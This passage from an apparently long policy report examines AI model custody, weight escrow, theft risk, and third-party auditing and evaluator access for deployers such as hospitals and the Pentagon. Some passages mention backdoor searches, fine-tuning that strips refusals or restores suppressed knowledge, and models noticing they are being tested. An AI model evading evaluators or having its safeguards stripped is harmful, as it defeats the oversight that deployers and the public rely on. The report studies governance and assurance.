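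The appeals court relied heavily on the third concern, which has little to do with remote control. A model retains the refusals it learned in training wherever its weights are held. In the 2025 case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Moving that version onto the agency's own servers would not have prevented those refusals. The agency needed a version with different training or settings, which the supplier could provide without giving up custody of the weights.

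### What a copy on site would solve

People on both sides of the dispute mix up several reasons for wanting a copy of a model. The comparison below is original analysis. It distinguishes a sealed copy, which the deployer can run on its own machine but can't read, from a readable one.

| Reason | Sealed copy on site | Readable copy on site | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the service running | Helps, unless it needs the provider's permission to run | Helps | Long contract, hosted frozen copy or escrow |
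| Controlling updates | Solves it | Solves it | Version pinning or a hosted frozen copy |
| Keeping data secret | Solves most of it | Solves most of it | A secure enclave, where the rules allow one |
| Avoiding the vendor's limits | Removes live filters at most | Allows retraining as well | A different contract or a special version |
| Verifying the model | Fixes which file runs | Allows any test | Tests run by the provider or in an enclave |

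Los Alamos mainly needs secrecy. If its scientists can't send classified work to a commercial data centre, the model has to run on site, but they don't need to be able to read its weights. The Claude Gov arrangement also keeps prompts from the supplier, although the contractor or cloud provider running the machine may need its own security clearance.

The hospital wants to be able to refuse a new version until its consultants have tested it, as the Pentagon can with Claude Gov. A hosted frozen copy could allow this if the provider agreed to keep one version running unchanged for several years. The main cost is hardware. If each of the hospital's 300 daily letters takes ten seconds, its copy would work for 50 minutes a day and be idle for more than 96% of the time. Twenty hospitals of that size could share one frozen copy with time to spare, provided they didn't all send their letters at once.

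Continuity is a stronger reason for custody, but what helps depends on what might interrupt the service. A hosted copy would be enough for a hospital that only fears a model's retirement, but it is no use to a military base that loses its connection. Neither a hosted copy nor one on site helps against a ban on using the model. After the president's order, several agencies blocked Claude within days, and they would have had to block a copy on their own servers too. Similarly, a private deployer whose licence expired could have a working model that it had no right to run.

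### Custody and the vendor's limits

Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude only by contract. The company could not enforce the restrictions technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude, yet the Pentagon still wanted the contract changed. A readable copy of the weights under the same contract would have left the Pentagon legally bound by the same restrictions.

Holding readable weights could help a deployer remove refusals that come from training. Che and colleagues found in experiments with an open-weight model that a little fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to suppress. The Pentagon could probably train away many refusals if it were able and licensed to modify the weights. It would then have a new model to validate and could no longer rely on the developer's safety tests.

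Some of the limits a vendor places on a model's use are also evidence about its reliability. Amodei said that Anthropic's proposals reflected its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon was entitled to doubt this and run its own tests. But if Claude can't reliably identify a military target, removing the ban on autonomous weapons won't make it more accurate. A hospital whose supplier prohibits using a model for diagnosis should ask for the test results behind that rule before it asks for an exemption.

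Verification is the only reason in the table that can require a readable copy, and an army that suspects its supplier of planting a backdoor has the best case for one. Even then, as the UK AI Security Institute's auditing contest showed, a readable copy would help the army search for a backdoor but wouldn't guarantee that it found one.

### Escrow

A deployer that fears losing its supplier could use escrow. In ordinary software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A version for AI models could work like this:

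1. The provider deposits the encrypted weights, along with the serving software, settings, hidden prompts and a digest of each file.
2. The escrow agent runs the deposit on some of the hospital's stored letters and checks that the labels match the hospital's records. Otherwise, nobody might discover a missing file until the day the hospital needed it.
3. The contract lists the events that trigger release, such as bankruptcy or withdrawal without a year's notice. It also gives the hospital a licence to use the released model for a fixed time.
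4. If one of these events happens, the agent releases the decryption key or runs the model on the hospital's behalf.

The provider may worry that the agent will steal the model. It can split the key so that the agent has only half of what it needs. Suppose the key is 1011. The provider picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, and gives it to the agent. It then compares the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

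1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

A bank holds the result, 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back the key, because 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Either share alone is random and reveals nothing about the key. A real key would have 256 digits, but the method is the same. The agent and the bank would have to collude to open the weights early.

The check in step 2 requires briefly decrypting the model, so the provider might want it done in an enclave. The hospital also needs suitable hardware, or a contract with someone who has it. A dispute with the provider over the release could take weeks, and the hospital would need another way to sort letters in the meantime. Escrow is therefore a reasonable way to prepare for a supplier's collapse, but it works poorly for an outage.

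An escrow contract could also let an independent examiner open the deposit to investigate a serious unexplained failure, even if the provider was still in business. The examiner could test the exact version that failed, with its settings, without giving the hospital the weights. The provider would have to agree to this before the failure, since it would have much less reason to agree afterwards.

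### Every copy is another target

RAND (2024) explains why weights are attractive to thieves. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who stole such a model's weights would avoid the training expense and could run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy or restrict its use.

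The risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy has an independent chance p of theft in a year, the chance that thieves get at least one of n copies is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an invented figure, ten copies bring the yearly risk of theft to 9.6% and 50 copies bring it to 39.5%. If nine sites each have a 0.1% risk and a tenth has a 5% risk, the total is 5.9%, nearly all of it from the tenth. A provider that gave copies to ten hospitals would therefore face a risk that depended mainly on the hospital with the worst security. The hospitals would also have too little reason to spend money on protection, because most of the damage from a theft would fall on the provider and the public.

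RAND sets out five security levels for companies that develop AI models, based on interviews with 32 experts who sometimes disagreed. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should withstand organised cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations. A thief can use a customer's copy of the weights just as well as the developer's, so it makes sense to hold the customer to the same level as the developer.

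Most hospitals would find it hard to reach Level 3. Criminal gangs often lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom, and a hospital that can't keep them out has not reached that level. A nuclear weapons laboratory should be a safer place for weights because it has guards, vetted staff and a classified network. But an insider might still copy the weights, and researchers from three laboratories share Venado.

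RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require reading all of its weights. It recommends interfaces that let people run the model but make copying difficult, and includes them in Level 3. Venado's users could work through such an interface, leaving only a few administrators, or nobody, able to read the weights. This would also suit the hospital, whose consultants need labels and perhaps a probe score. It would suit an army hunting for backdoors less well, because its analysts need deeper access. The army could give a small team a readable copy on an isolated machine and use sealed copies everywhere else.

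The provider's potential loss also shrinks as a model ages. Open-weight models have overtaken o3, so someone who stole it from Venado today would gain few abilities that downloadable models lack, though they might still learn some of OpenAI's trade secrets. A provider could keep its newest model on its own servers and license sealed copies for customers' machines once open models had caught up. The hospital, which takes six months to validate any model, could start testing through the ordinary interface and install its copy when the tests were finished.

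## Relying on checks made by vendors and auditors

Few hospitals will ever hold a leading model's weights, but a hospital may still want a result that depends on them, such as whether a search for backdoors found anything. Someone who already has access can run the search and report the result. The hospital then doesn't need access, but it does need reasons to believe that the searchers examined the right model and would have reported any backdoors they found.

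### How banks handle models they can't inspect

Banks have bought models from vendors for decades, often without seeing the code. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on managing the risks of models. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but supervisors can still act against a bank whose management of models is unsafe or breaks the law.

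Under the new guidance, a vendor may withhold the code, data and methods behind a model, but the bank still has to manage the risk. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, the data used to develop it and its performance. Its own staff or an outside party should validate the model, normally before the bank first uses it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. For example, if a vendor's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 320 do, the bank has found a serious error without reading any code.

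A footnote in this guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls themselves. So the guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not a language model that summarises loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also said that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

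On November 4, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative AI and agents. It calls all AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The framework bases a bank's controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and they may adapt the older principles when they rely on outside models or on models that change continuously.

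Regulators also seem increasingly willing to let banks rely on checks made by others. Guidance they proposed in September would let a bank consider results from auditors, consultants, industry consortia and standards bodies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank could also decide that other evidence makes up for a vendor's refusal to allow site visits or share certain information. The bank would remain liable for what the vendor does in regulated banking activities. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a related plan for an independent body that would help certify banks' vendors.

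A hospital could copy this approach, which lets outside parties do some of the checking but leaves the buyer responsible for the outcome. But the April guidance doesn't specify how thorough an outside party's check must be, or how confident a bank may be in the result.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for both. AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google's double-blind pilot, led the work. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to gain from more auditing.

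One proposal would have independent auditors verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, using information that the companies don't publish. Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicating how much confidence readers should place in it. The separate levels AL1 to AL3 describe only the access, information and time that an evaluator gets.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access to models | What a reader might learn | What could go undetected |
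|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and logits; filters on or off | Three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with new cyberattacks | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; all safeguards removable; some training data | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
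| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; training data | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds inspection of weights and hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

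At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered and check that the models they examined are the ones the company deploys. The hospital should prefer AAL-2, because a good result for a different version is of little use. If 500 hospitals use the model, a $1 million audit costs $2,000 per hospital.

Auditors at both of these levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, an assumption an army can't make if it suspects its vendor. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a reader who thinks the company would cheat at any opportunity. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 not yet feasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

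The hospital or army that reads the report needs no access to the model at any level, even AAL-4, where the auditors can inspect the weights.

Readers can also misapply a correct audit to something the auditors didn't examine, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For instance, a company may make special versions of a model for particular customers. The Pentagon would therefore learn little about Claude Gov from an audit of the commercial version of Claude.

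### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden fault. An auditor looks for the fault and finds nothing. If the auditor's methods detect such faults with probability d and never raise false alarms, the remaining chance of a fault is:

p(fault | clean audit) = 0.05 × (1 − d) / (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95)

A clean audit lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.1% if d is 60%, but only to 4.5% if d is 10%.

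Auditors rarely know d, and it can be low even when they have the weights, as it was in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing contest. They can estimate it by trying the same methods on models with planted faults, which researchers have already built. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, but such an estimate would help the hospital more than knowing how many hours the auditor worked.

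### What the law requires

Companies can sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes". They think these match AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but the Code doesn't list the access that belongs to each.

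The Code is more specific about a company's own evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), adequate access for them includes written reasoning and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. The Code treats an evaluation period of at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods.

Regulators have stronger powers than private evaluators. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the company's documents don't settle whether it complies or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request source code and access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and it can fine a company that refuses. A hospital can't use these powers, though it might benefit if the Commission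 published its findings.

The US has approached this through military purchasing. Section 1533 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will develop a standard way to assess its AI models. Section 1535 creates a committee to study longer-term advances in AI. Apollo Research suggests using these provisions to get evaluators deeper access when the government buys models for high-stakes work. That could help an army more than a general right to evaluate would, because a buyer can make evaluation a condition of the contract.

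### How long evaluators get

In practice, outside evaluators have often had far fewer than 20 business days. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table converts some of these figures into business days, counting every weekday as a business day.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported | Business days |
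|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR, which measures AI abilities | Three weeks of testing | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release | At most 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | 8 days | 6 |

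METR came closest to the Code's figure. It first had access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release, though it isn't clear whether that access lasted until then. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

These figures don't prove that anyone broke the Code, which allows for exceptions. Many companies don't publish how much time evaluators had, so typical practice could be better or worse. The list ends with GPT-5.5, which is now a generation old.

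Short access periods mostly limit evaluators to tests they have already built. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A hospital that saw Apollo's name in the safety report could easily assume that Apollo had approved the model.

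Evaluators may also test a version that differs from the one customers get. SecureBio, for example, assessed two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The hospital would need to know whether OpenAI changed anything important afterwards.

### Equal access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research and AVERI propose that a company's outside evaluators get access equivalent to its own staff's. For example, if employees steer a model away from noticing that it is in a test, outsiders should be able to do the same. The company could refuse only if it showed that the evaluators didn't need the access or that another method would work as well. This would put the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about the model than they do.

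Under an equal-access rule alone, a company that never examined activations in its own tests would not have to offer them to anyone else. The proposal therefore adds a minimum level of access, which includes unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions with weaker safeguards. This minimum probably matters more for small or careless developers, whose own tests may be shallow.

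Outsiders with the same tools as a company's staff would still have less time. Staff can study a model for months while they train it. An outsider with eight days will miss things, especially if they spend the first few learning how the tools work.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its filters learns how to get around its safeguards, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's trade secrets to another.

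Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and confidentiality agreements. These take staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up. Standard contract terms would shorten negotiations, and one employee could handle the evaluators' questions. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need prompt answers, so a company that assigned nobody to help could waste much of an audit.

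Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies often pay for outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. But these payments suggest only that companies think their current, mostly shallow arrangements are worthwhile, and the same companies might judge access to activations quite differently. Enclaves or a research interface could reduce the security risk of deeper access, although somebody would still have to set them up.

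### What an audit report has to state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. They also want it to list anything the auditors excluded and why, including any access the company denied them. The table below adapts these requirements for a deployer deciding whether to use a particular model.

| Item | What the report should state | What the hospital can do with it |
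|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version, preferably with a digest of the weights | Compare it with the version it uses |
| Configuration | System prompt, filters, tools, number format and reasoning settings | Look for differences from its own service |
| Access | What the auditors could read or change, and what the company refused | Work out which faults they could have seen |
| Methods | The tests, the number of cases and the detection rate on planted faults | Judge how much a clean result means |
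| Failures | Every serious problem, including those fixed before publication | Check whether the fix reached its version |
| Independence | Who paid, any financial ties and what the company could change in the report | Judge whether the auditor would report bad news |
| Expiry | An end date and the changes that cancel the conclusions | Know when it needs a new audit |

The entry on failures matters because companies may fix problems before an audit report comes out. The report's conclusion can then be accurate for the repaired model but wrong for an older version that the hospital has pinned and will keep using until it validates a new one.

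An auditor can't easily be independent of a company that pays it. A contract can forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that audit firms avoid depending on one client. In other industries, concern often begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few leading AI companies that specialist auditors may struggle to stay below that. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit, but Brundage and colleagues leave open who.

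Expiry is the easiest item to overlook, but a provider could change the model before the auditors finish writing. Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger this. The hospital could write its own rule into the contract, for example that any change to the weights, system prompt or filters suspends its reliance on the audit until the auditor has reviewed the change.

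The hospital may never see some of these details, because outsiders would usually get a summary or a redacted version. A redaction that protects a trade secret could also remove the system prompt or the list of failed tests. Before it signs a contract, the hospital should ask for the missing items under a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses without a good reason, the hospital can assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable, as Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do.

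Even a complete audit report won't include the model's error rate on the hospital's own letters, because the auditor hasn't seen them and doesn't know how the hospital's consultants define "urgent". Epic's sepsis model worked much better at some hospitals than at others, so an accurate audit at one could have badly misled another.

The hospital could ask the auditor to test the model on a batch of the hospital's labelled letters as part of the audit. The consultants would still have to supply the labels, and the result would apply only while the mix of letters stayed much the same.
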